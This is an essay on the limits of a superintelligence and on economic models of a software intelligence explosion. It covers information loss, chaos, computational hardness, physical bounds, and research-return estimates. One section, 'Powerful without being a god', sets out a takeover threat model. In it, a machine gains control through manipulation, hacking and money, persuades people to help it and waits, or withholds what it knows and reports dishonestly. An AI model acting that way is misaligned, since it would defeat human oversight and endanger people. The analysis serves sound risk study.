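Many critics think the religious language shows that the singularity is really a religious idea. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes the most detailed case. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) lists three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: believers feel alienated from the world, they long for a heavenly new one, and they expect to live there in purified bodies. Geraci finds all three in popular books about robots and AI. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die, and they look forward to a virtual world that people will enter as uploaded minds. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) adds that both kinds of believer think the outcome is certain, the ancient ones because God has planned it and the modern ones because evolution leads there.

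Michael Zimmerman (2008), in *The Singularity: A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?*, traces the idea to a different part of Christianity, the doctrine of theosis, which holds that humans can become God or godlike. He follows the doctrine from St Paul through Luther and Hegel to Kurzweil. In Hegel's version, God becomes fully real through human history, while in Kurzweil's, our posthuman descendants complete the process by spreading intelligence through all the matter in the universe.

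Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, cares more about what the belief does to people who don't share it. The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI* quotes his 2010 description of it as "a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture". He thinks it comes from fear, and says in Big Think's *Singularity Is a Religion Just for Digital Geeks* that computer scientists are as terrified by the human condition as everyone else. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, compares AI companies to a priesthood that makes people labour for a deity and keeps the proceeds. He points to machine translation, which relied on fresh examples from millions of human translators. The companies didn't pay for these examples and presented the result as the work of an intelligent machine.

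Torres makes a related complaint about the "digital afterlife". Traditional religions at least teach that the poor can enter heaven, but Torres expects billionaires to keep the digital one for themselves, as they already do with gated communities and private bunkers.

These comparisons are mostly accurate, but they don't show that the predictions are false. Geraci deliberately leaves that question aside in a 2010 paper, but says in *Engineering Prophecies* that the connection makes transcendent machines less likely, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. That record is a good reason to ignore a prophet whose only evidence is a vision. But Geraci notes that Kurzweil and Moravec point to technical achievements, and a critic has to address those directly.

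Kurzweil accepts the resemblance. In the documentary he says it is "not accidental", because religion and technology pursue the same human goals. This is a good answer, since people prayed for protection from smallpox for centuries before vaccination eradicated it. Geraci's own material on Japan also supports Kurzweil. When Japanese factories introduced industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers, but the rituals gave no evidence about whether the robots would weld properly.

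The resemblance does give people a reason to check for wishful thinking. Kurzweil has wanted to defeat death since his father died, and he predicts that the singularity will arrive in the year he would turn 97. A forecast needs better evidence than most when its author badly wants it to be true and expects it to happen just in time to save his own life.

Some critics of the 2010s wrongly assumed that a field full of religious hopes couldn't achieve its technical goals. In 2014 Lanier cited fully autonomous cars and fully conversational programs as examples of overpromising. By 2026, driverless taxis carried paying passengers in several American cities, and chatbot conversations were ordinary. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published a list of Google Translate's mistakes to show how little it understood. Five years later he said in an interview that language models had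 badly shaken his beliefs about how far off thinking machines were. Lanier's complaint about unpaid contributors has held up better, since language models learned from text that millions of people wrote, mostly without payment.

### What nobody wrote down

Omniscience fails first on facts that have left too little evidence. Call the fact X, the surviving record Y, and whatever a mind concludes from the record Z. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

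I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Z) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X. This is the data-processing inequality. It says that thinking about a record can't produce more information about the fact than the record contains.

Suppose a clerk rolls a red die and a blue die, writes down only the total, and puts the dice away. Identifying one of the 36 possible rolls takes about 5.2 bits of information. The total supplies 3.3 bits on average, so the note lacks the other 1.9. If the note says 7, six rolls fit it equally well. A superintelligence with only the note would guess the right roll one time in six, no more often than a child would.

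The theorem applies to a particular record, and a clever investigator may find another. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of charcoal, and people later destroyed many by trying to unroll them. In 2023 and 2024, contestants in a public competition used machine learning to read passages from X-ray scans of unopened scrolls, where the ink had survived. So it is hard to be sure which records are gone, and a superintelligence would probably recover some that we think are lost.

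A superintelligence would struggle to work out what a letter said if somebody burned it unread in 1820. Physicists generally think that the exact state of the ash, the smoke and the light from the fire still determines what the letter said. But any light that escaped into space is now about 206 light years away, and nothing can catch up with it.

Moravec and Kurzweil expect future minds to "resurrect" the dead by simulating them, and Geraci reports that they think the replicas could be perfect or nearly so. The physicist Frank Tipler went further in 1994. According to Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, he argued that a godlike machine at the end of time would revive every creature that ever lived.

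Kurzweil hopes to recreate his father partly from the papers his father left. Those papers could support a convincing imitation. But if his father had 100 private memories that left no trace, each of an event that could equally well have gone one of two ways, the chance that the replica would have them all right is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Nobody could check, because if anyone knew what had really happened, the memories would have left a trace.

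### The weather next year

Other facts are unavailable because they haven't happened yet. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecaster who starts with slightly wrong measurements ends up badly wrong. If errors grow tenfold every τ days, a forecast stays useful for

T = τ × log₁₀(largest acceptable error / initial error)

Each tenfold improvement in measurement therefore adds the same number of days to the forecast. For ordinary weather outside the tropics, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a tenfold improvement would add up to five days. Good forecasts now reach roughly ten days ahead. Forecasters would need about 71 more tenfold improvements to predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon a year from now. A thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree would have to become accurate to 10⁻⁷² of a degree, and long before that it would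 be measuring the motion of single molecules.

Errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that successive improvements in measurement would therefore extend forecasts by less and less, so the weather could never be predicted more than a few weeks ahead.

Work with AI has cast some doubt on that figure. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions in GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, and got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead. But they found the adjustments by working backwards from the weather that followed, which a forecaster can't know in advance. Tobias Selz and George Craig had found that a similar model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so such models may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

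Someone who can't predict a system might still control it. Dyson recalled that von Neumann hoped to control the weather by predicting its stable parts and nudging the unstable ones. Dyson thought chaos had ruined the plan, but physicists have since steered small chaotic systems in the laboratory with tiny, well-timed pushes, so the idea isn't absurd. To control the weather, though, even a superintelligence would have to keep measuring and pushing, with instruments and machinery all over the planet.

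### Four hundred choices

Some answers are hard to compute even when all the facts are known. Suppose a planner must make n yes-or-no choices and can find the best combination only by trying all 2ⁿ of them. A computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

| Yes-or-no choices | Time at 10¹⁸ combinations a second | Time on a computer a million times faster |
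| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 1.2 seconds | About a microsecond |
| 80 | 14 days | 1.2 seconds |
| 100 | 40,000 years | 15 days |
| 120 | 42 billion years | 42,000 years |

The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the visible universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, which is just under 2³⁹⁹. Even if every operation had tested a different combination of 400 yes-or-no choices, they couldn't have covered all 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations.

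The obvious reply is that intelligence consists largely of finding answers without trying every possibility. Protein folding is an example. If each of 100 links in a protein could take three shapes, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ arrangements. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that simplified versions of the problem are extremely hard in the worst case, and sceptics cited this against Yudkowsky's story of a machine that predicts how proteins fold. AlphaFold later largely succeeded at making such predictions. Evolution had selected proteins that fold reliably, so the real cases were much easier than the worst ones. To argue that a superintelligence could not solve a problem, a sceptic has to show that the problem has no regularities that would similarly make it easier.

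Cryptographers try to design problems that have no clever shortcut. A modern encryption key can have 256 bits, and as far as anyone knows an attacker can do little better than guess. A large quantum computer would cut the work to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still hopeless. But nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, and a superintelligence might find one.

A superintelligence running on a computer, however large, could not answer every question. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can always tell whether other programs will eventually stop. Suppose one could, and call it H. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

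Turing's theorem rules out literal omniscience, but it matters less in practice than people sometimes assume. It shows that no single method can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, not that any particular program is beyond understanding. In 2024, a group of mostly amateur mathematicians settled a famous case by proving that, among the simplest abstract computers with five internal states, any that stops does so within 47,176,870 steps. A superintelligence could probably settle much harder cases, but some would always remain unsolved.

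### Thinking and finding out

In a 2008 essay, Kevin Kelly gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem without further experiments. He was answering Kurzweil's supporters, who expected a superintelligence to cure ageing almost at once. Kelly argued that no mind could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers. Somebody would have to experiment on living cells, which take time to grow old.

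Yudkowsky published perhaps the boldest statement of the opposite view in the same year. He wrote that a perfect reasoner connected to a webcam might have thought of general relativity, as one hypothesis among others, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. He claimed only that it would consider the theory, which it couldn't have confirmed from those frames. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Einstein's and Newton's theories differ by less than one part in a billion, while a webcam picture 1,000 pixels high shows the apple's position to about one part in a thousand. The data-processing inequality implies that no amount of thought about those frames would reveal which theory is right.

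Even so, Yudkowsky has a point against Kelly. Scientists rarely get all they could out of their data. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used existing observations of small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet must be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune on the first night they looked. Published papers may contain the evidence for many similar discoveries, and a mind that could remember all of those papers would find some quickly.

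Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offered a way to weigh these considerations in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Economists ask how much a farm's output rises with one more worker or one more field, and Amodei asks the same about intelligence. An air force with plenty of pilots and no planes gains little from more pilots. He lists what might play the part of the planes:

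- The outside world is slow, because cells and animals take time to grow.
- Some sciences lack data, such as particle physics, where new results depend on new accelerators.
- Some systems are chaotic or otherwise too complex to predict.
- Laws and people's habits stand in the way, as with clinical trials.
- Physical laws forbid some things altogether.

Amodei still expects enormous progress, because a clever enough mind can often work around an obstacle, for instance by designing an experiment that gives an answer sooner. He guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. His company sells AI, and no one has yet seen biology move at that speed. But even this roughly tenfold acceleration is far below what thinkism implies. Kurzweil's fast-thinking scientists were supposed to get through a century of progress in an hour.

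### How high the ceiling is

A simpler objection to omnipotence is that physics limits what any computer can do. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein found that an object of radius R and energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. In 2000 Lloyd calculated that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second. The table compares these limits with the brain, using Kurzweil's estimate of its speed and a rough figure for its memory.

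| | Human brain | Physical limit | Limit divided by brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculations a second on 20 watts | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10²¹ bits erased (Landauer) | About 300,000 |
| Bits held in an object the size and mass of a brain | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁴² (Bekenstein) | About 10²⁷ |
| Operations a second in one kilogram | 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ (Lloyd) | About 10³⁴ |

The comparisons are rough. One calculation may erase many bits, which would shrink the gap in the top row, but a computer that erased almost no bits could avoid Landauer's limit. Nobody could build Lloyd's computer in any ordinary sense, because it would convert all its mass to energy and run at hundreds of millions of degrees.

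Critics are right that growth can't continue forever. If a kilogram of computer did 10¹⁴ operations a second today and doubled its speed every 16 months, it would reach Lloyd's limit in a little over 160 years. But the brain is nowhere near the physical limits, so proponents are also right that physics alone gives no reason to think machines will stop at our level. Even so, a machine's power doesn't necessarily grow in step with its speed. A computer at Lloyd's limit would do about 10³⁴ times as many operations as a brain of the same mass, but in an exhaustive search this would let it handle only about 114 more yes-or-no choices, because each added choice doubles the number of combinations to check.

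Ord warns that writers on self-improvement sometimes assume it would end only at the limits of intelligence, and treat the resulting machine as perfectly rational or omniscient. Self-improvement could stop much earlier. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may waste most of its computing power. Training data might lack knowledge that people never put into words. Growth might also run out of material, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars and collecting the others would take a very long time.

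### Access to everything

Even if a superintelligence knew far more than any person, and people could connect to it perfectly, the promise that they would then have all information has a logical problem. Some information is useful only while other people don't have it. A password that everyone knows protects nothing, and a company can't make a sealed bid if its rivals can read the figure. Total access would also abolish privacy, so people would have strong reasons to keep things out of the system. Whoever ran the computers would have reasons to charge for the rest. Torres's question about who would own the computers applies to information as much as to immortality.

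Unlike a library, a superintelligence might choose not to share what it knows. Good had made it a condition that the machine be docile, but Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or robins.

People who got an answer from a superintelligence might not understand it. This already happens in chess. Computers have worked out the perfect move in every position with seven pieces or fewer, and anyone can look them up online. In one of these positions, White can force checkmate, but it takes 549 moves, and grandmasters who follow the moves can't explain most of them.

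With OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, mathematicians faced the problem of checking answers they could never have found. Such checks are sometimes possible. Suppose you are colour-blind, and a friend claims that two balls that look identical to you are red and green. You hide them behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, and ask your friend whether you did. Someone who couldn't see a difference would be right half the time, and would answer correctly 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. If your friend does so, you can be practically certain that the balls differ, even though you can't see the difference yourself.

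In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker with limited computing power can verify an untrustworthy machine's claims about some extremely hard mathematical problems by asking it random questions, even if the machine has unlimited computing power. His result is a strong argument against the view that people could never check a superior mind.

Asking a series of quick questions can verify a superintelligence's answer only when the original question has an exact answer. If a superintelligence recommended a school reform and promised that crime would fall in 30 years, this method couldn't settle whether it was right. People could sensibly check how its shorter forecasts had turned out, but a machine could be accurate about next month and wrong or dishonest about 2056.

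### Powerful without being a god

These limits mean that a superintelligence would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, but it could still endanger people or transform their lives. Humans face all of the same limits, yet they have taken over most of the planet from stronger and faster animals.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists the abilities a machine would need to take control: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. None of these abilities is godlike, and a machine that was good enough at the last could use it to acquire the rest. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare people facing a superintelligence to Aztecs seeing a European ship for the first time. The Aztecs couldn't have guessed that the strangers had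 guns, and the Spaniards' lack of omnipotence wouldn't have protected them.

The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is the best evidence that a machine could be dangerous without being godlike. But better weapons alone might not have been enough for the Spanish. They lost badly when the Aztecs first drove them out of the capital, and they took it in 1521 only with the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies.

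Ord similarly writes that even an optimal reasoner "would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and could lose a game from a bad enough starting position. In Connect Four, for example, the player who moves first can always win, so a child with a table of the correct moves would beat any superintelligence that had to go second.

In a contest with a superintelligence, people would start with large advantages because they control the power stations, chip factories and data centers. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine connected to the internet could earn money, persuade or pay people to help it, and wait. If they are right, the outcome depends largely on how much control people give the machine before they learn its goals.

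## The equations of self-improvement since 2024

The time people would have to learn a machine's goals depends partly on how fast it improves. In 1985, Solomonoff tried to calculate that speed by assuming that machines did the research that made computing cheaper. Recent models mostly apply the same idea to software, because a company can start using a better program almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years to manufacture and install. These models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity across an economy.

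### Replacing the researchers

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured so that A doubles when a program can do the same work with half the computing power. Let L be the amount of research labour. Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. It is easier to read after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate unless more researchers join.

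The number of human researchers therefore has to grow just to keep the growth rate steady. Each time A doubles, L has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ). The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. Each doubling of A requires 1.64 times as many researchers when r is 1.4, and 2.7 times as many when r is 0.7.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, each doubling of A also doubles L, because software that needs half as much computing power lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1.4, doubling L exceeds the 64 per cent increase required to keep the growth rate constant, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, doubling L is not enough, and progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing. The threshold is r = 1, where the growth rate stays the same.

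To find out when A would reach infinity, replace L with kA, where k is a constant. The equation becomes

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

where c combines the constants. Let ε = λ − β, which is positive whenever r is above 1. The growth rate is then G = cA^ε, and differentiating it gives dG/dt = εG². This means that 1/G falls at the constant rate ε. If the growth rate starts at g, then 1/G starts at 1/g and reaches zero at

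T* = 1/(εg)

At that date, T, both A and its growth rate become infinite. Before then, the growth rate rises hyperbolically, in proportion to 1/(T − t), so it is ten times its starting value once 90 per cent of the time to T has passed.

In this form of the model, the number of AI researchers grows but they never become more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But adding researchers may also help less than it does in the model. In a 2025 article for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill write that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

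### Estimating r from papers and payrolls

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. To measure output, they used existing estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance had fallen. To measure input, they counted the papers published in each subfield.

Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 per cent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so even its lower end is just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so r could well be below 1 in either.

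They also estimated r using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025 instead of papers. If progress was steady over that period, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research input. They put the continuous annual growth rates at 1.1 for software quality (a tripling every year), 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight because it took up roughly that share of research spending. Research input therefore grew at a rate of about 1.15 a year, which makes r about 0.96. The central figures from the two methods fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

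Both methods have serious problems. A count of language papers misses some of the work behind language models, such as residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. OpenAI's staff numbers leave out the academic research that the company draws on. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has probably grown more slowly, in which case including it would raise r.

Chan and colleagues describe an error in the other direction. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some software advances, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), pay off mainly on very large computers. Some of the apparent return to research may therefore come from added computing power, in which case r would be lower if the supply of computers stopped growing. The estimates also measure the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of AI systems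 that can do research depends on the computing power needed to run one.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues turned the paper-based estimates into a timetable. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so ε is 0.39 and each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, the next would take about 3.4 months and the one after that about 2.6. After nine doublings, which would take 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

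This assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress. It also assumes that software can become about 360 times as efficient, because a tenfold speed-up takes 8.5 doublings of efficiency. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. The same arithmetic reaches infinity at 19 months, only about two months after the tenfold speed-up, so the model must fail by then.

The timetable is also sensitive to the inputs, as other plausible values in the same equation show.

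| Assumptions | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
| --- | --- |
| λ = 1.40, β = 1.01, first doubling in 4.5 months | 17 months |
| The same, but first doubling in 7.6 months | 29 months |
| Same r, but λ = 1 and β = 0.72 | 23 months |
| r = 1.9, β = 1.01 | 9 months |
| r = 1.2, β = 1.01 | 31 months |
| r = 1.05, β = 1.01 | nearly 10 years |
| r = 1 or less | never |

The second row uses the tripling a year that Ho and Whitfill assumed for language models. The third row matters because a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope that r is still roughly right even though the data can't determine λ and β separately. It may be, but the timetable depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio.

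Forethought's earlier report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought then simulated the process with computing power held constant in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* It found that overall AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as its recent pace and might be more than ten times as fast. A thirtyfold speed-up would need a major change in how AI works. Forethought warns readers not to trust the exact numbers.

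### When ideas run out or researchers collide

Diminishing returns are the best-studied friction, and r already includes them. Thorstad compared them to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. According to the paper-based estimates, AI researchers would multiply fast enough to make up for them. But r can't stay above 1 forever, because software must eventually approach the limit of what the hardware allows.

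A related limit is how many researchers can usefully work at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models. Leading companies employ a few thousand human researchers.

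That looks like strong evidence for an explosion, but it also exposes a weakness in the equation. If a company replaced 2,000 researchers with 20 million, a λ of 1.40 would immediately make progress about 400,000 times as fast. The 17-month timetable avoids this absurd result by starting at today's pace and ignoring the jump. Economists first tested the equation on economies where research grew by a few per cent a year, so it may not apply to a ten-thousandfold increase. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early language models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments and some discoveries have to come before others.

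### Computers to experiment on

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to run on. How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists often describe the choice between two inputs with a formula such as

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where F is effective research, K is computing power for experiments, and L is research labour. K and L both start at 1. If ρ is positive, labour can replace computing power. If ρ is negative, each input is worth little without the other. As L grows towards infinity with a negative ρ, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and F can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ).

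With a ρ of −0.2, the limit is 32. With a ρ of −0.1 it would be about 1,000, and with a ρ of −1 it would be only 2. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* similarly says that even an unlimited supply of "superintelligent God-like AIs" would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That speed is finite, but it would still allow ten years of progress in four months.

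*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how far labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It fits two versions of the formula. In the first, which counts all research computing power alike, labour is a good substitute for computing power. The second assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs. Under that assumption the two inputs are very strong complements, and a software explosion looks impossible.

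The second version gives such a different answer because more efficient software doesn't let a company run more of these experiments. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments, each a hundredth of the size of its largest training run. If its software becomes ten times as efficient, each of those experiments needs a tenth as much computing power. But the company can now train a model that would once have needed ten times the computing power, and if its experiments have to grow in proportion, it can still run only 100.

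Nobody knows which version is more accurate. Some techniques that work well in small models do little in large ones, which favours the second version. But researchers already predict how large models will perform by extrapolating from much smaller ones, and AI might get better at this. The ratio of computing power to researchers has also changed enormously over the past decade without either becoming a hard limit, which is some evidence against a very negative ρ, at least for computing power in general.

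Between these two cases, where ρ is zero, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), where a is the weight of computing power. More labour always helps, but each addition helps less. Ho and Whitfill put a at about two-thirds. If computing power stays fixed, that cuts r to a third of its previous value, so estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63. Replacing λ in the timetable with a third of 1.40, and changing nothing else, makes progress fall to half its initial pace within about ten months. Chan and colleagues say they leave computing power out of their calculation, but this adjustment is large enough to reverse the result.

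Ho and Whitfill think that better statistics on the past won't settle the matter and that companies or institutes should run experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and counting the improvements each one finds. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic, because AI that can't yet do all the research may run into diminishing returns that fully automated research would escape. The experiment with random budgets would still be a good start, because it would show how much human researchers depend on computing power.

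### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Data is another possible bottleneck. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers now work around this by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an AI can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. But checking an answer in biology may take months in a laboratory, so AI could improve itself for some time without getting much better at biology.

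Tasks that people can't automate are bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad described. Research could go a hundred times as fast only if these tasks made up no more than 1 per cent of the work. In a theoretical model by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, an explosion is still possible if automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate, or on how much they will matter.

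The last friction is training time. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and researchers can't fully use a new model until its training ends. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training another from scratch, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how much either method can shorten it. If some wait always remains, infinite growth is impossible, even without other frictions.

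### The time each round takes

The equation for dA/dt treats the feedback as instantaneous. In reality, a company designs a model, trains it, puts it to work, and only then starts on the next with its help. In August 2026, Ord analysed what happens when improvement comes in separate rounds. He calls the length of a round the generation time, and he proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

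- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability never rises by more than that total, however many rounds there are. If the lengths have a finite total but the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

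The table compares two cases in which capability starts at 1 and doubles every round, with the first round taking a year. In one case each round takes half as long as the one before, and in the other the rounds shorten the same way until they reach a minimum of three months.

| Months since the start | Rounds keep halving | Three-month minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 4 |
| 21 | 8 | 8 |
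| 22.5 | 16 | 8 |
| 24 | infinite | 16 |
| 36 | | 256 |
| 60 | | 65,536 |

The two cases are identical for the first 21 months. If the rounds keep halving in length, capability would reach infinity after two years even if each round only added 1. If no round can be shorter than three months, capability stays finite under any rule for the gains, even one that squares capability each round.

The rounds must shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If they take a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total still grows without limit, though slowly. A million rounds would take a little over 14 years.

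Whether growth is finite or infinite is therefore a poor guide to danger. Ord gives an example in which the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability A by 2^A. The lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, so A is finite at every date. But if A starts at 1, it passes 10⁶⁰⁰ after four rounds, or about two years. In his second example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. Capability becomes infinite after about a hundred years, but a year before then it has risen by only about 461.

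Li and colleagues reached a similar result in October 2026 with a fixed delay instead of separate rounds. In their equation, today's AI researchers run on the software of D months ago:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t − D))^λ

For the first D months, research labour depends only on software that already existed, so A is still finite when they end. The same reasoning applies to every later period of D months, so any fixed delay, however short, prevents A from reaching infinity.

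But growth is still extremely fast if r is above 1. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software 1,000 times as good as at the start would be a million times as good 6.4 months later, and a trillion times as good 6.4 months after that. This is the double exponential that Kurzweil preferred. The proof assumes that all the feedback goes through the delay, so it wouldn't cover a system that could use some improvements immediately.

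### Four phases and a plateau

Ord thinks that generation times almost certainly have a minimum. Some feedback loops are very short. An AI might rewrite the program that feeds it tasks in seconds, for example, but the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Improving how developers train models takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He considers the following course plausible:

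1. Human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In the table's three-month case, the second phase would take capability from doubling every year to doubling every three months, or 16-fold growth a year. Fast progress could cause trouble even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, people would have to adapt to a decade of progress every year.

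During the second phase, it would be hard to tell how far it would go. Suppose some measure of capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after that. In many economists' models, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would be finite at every date. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which seems sensible because the time between rounds is much easier to measure than intelligence.

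### Infinity on one scale, 100 per cent on another

The choice of measure can also create a singularity or hide one. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 per cent of its tasks today, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. Its success rate rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent over ten months. Now measure the same system by how many tasks it completes, on average, for each failure:

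| Months | Success rate | Tasks per failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The second measure follows the hyperbola 1/(T − t), but at T the system merely stops making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the equations first seemed to give an infinity. Physicists later showed that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

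A widely used measure of AI progress may behave in the same way. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. If this "time horizon" became infinite, the model would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience. Efficiency has a similar weakness, since today's kind of AI might do badly at tasks with no clear right answer even with unlimited computing power.

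Switching to a logarithmic scale causes less trouble, because a quantity and its logarithm reach infinity on the same date. The test for a singularity therefore gives the same result on both scales. The test for growth faster than exponential may give different results, because a logarithmic scale can make exponential growth look linear, as with chess ratings.

### A date with a wide margin

The equations so far assume that ideas arrive smoothly, so they give a single date. Li and colleagues instead let improvements arrive at random, more often as capability rises, with each one multiplying capability by a fixed factor. In this model, an explosion is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but randomness affects when it happens.

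They started with the values from the 17-month timetable. Without randomness, and with a slightly different definition of the initial pace, capability reaches infinity after 16.65 months. The table gives the results when improvements are random.

| Each improvement raises capability by | Average time to infinity | 90% range | Chance within a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost none |
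| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

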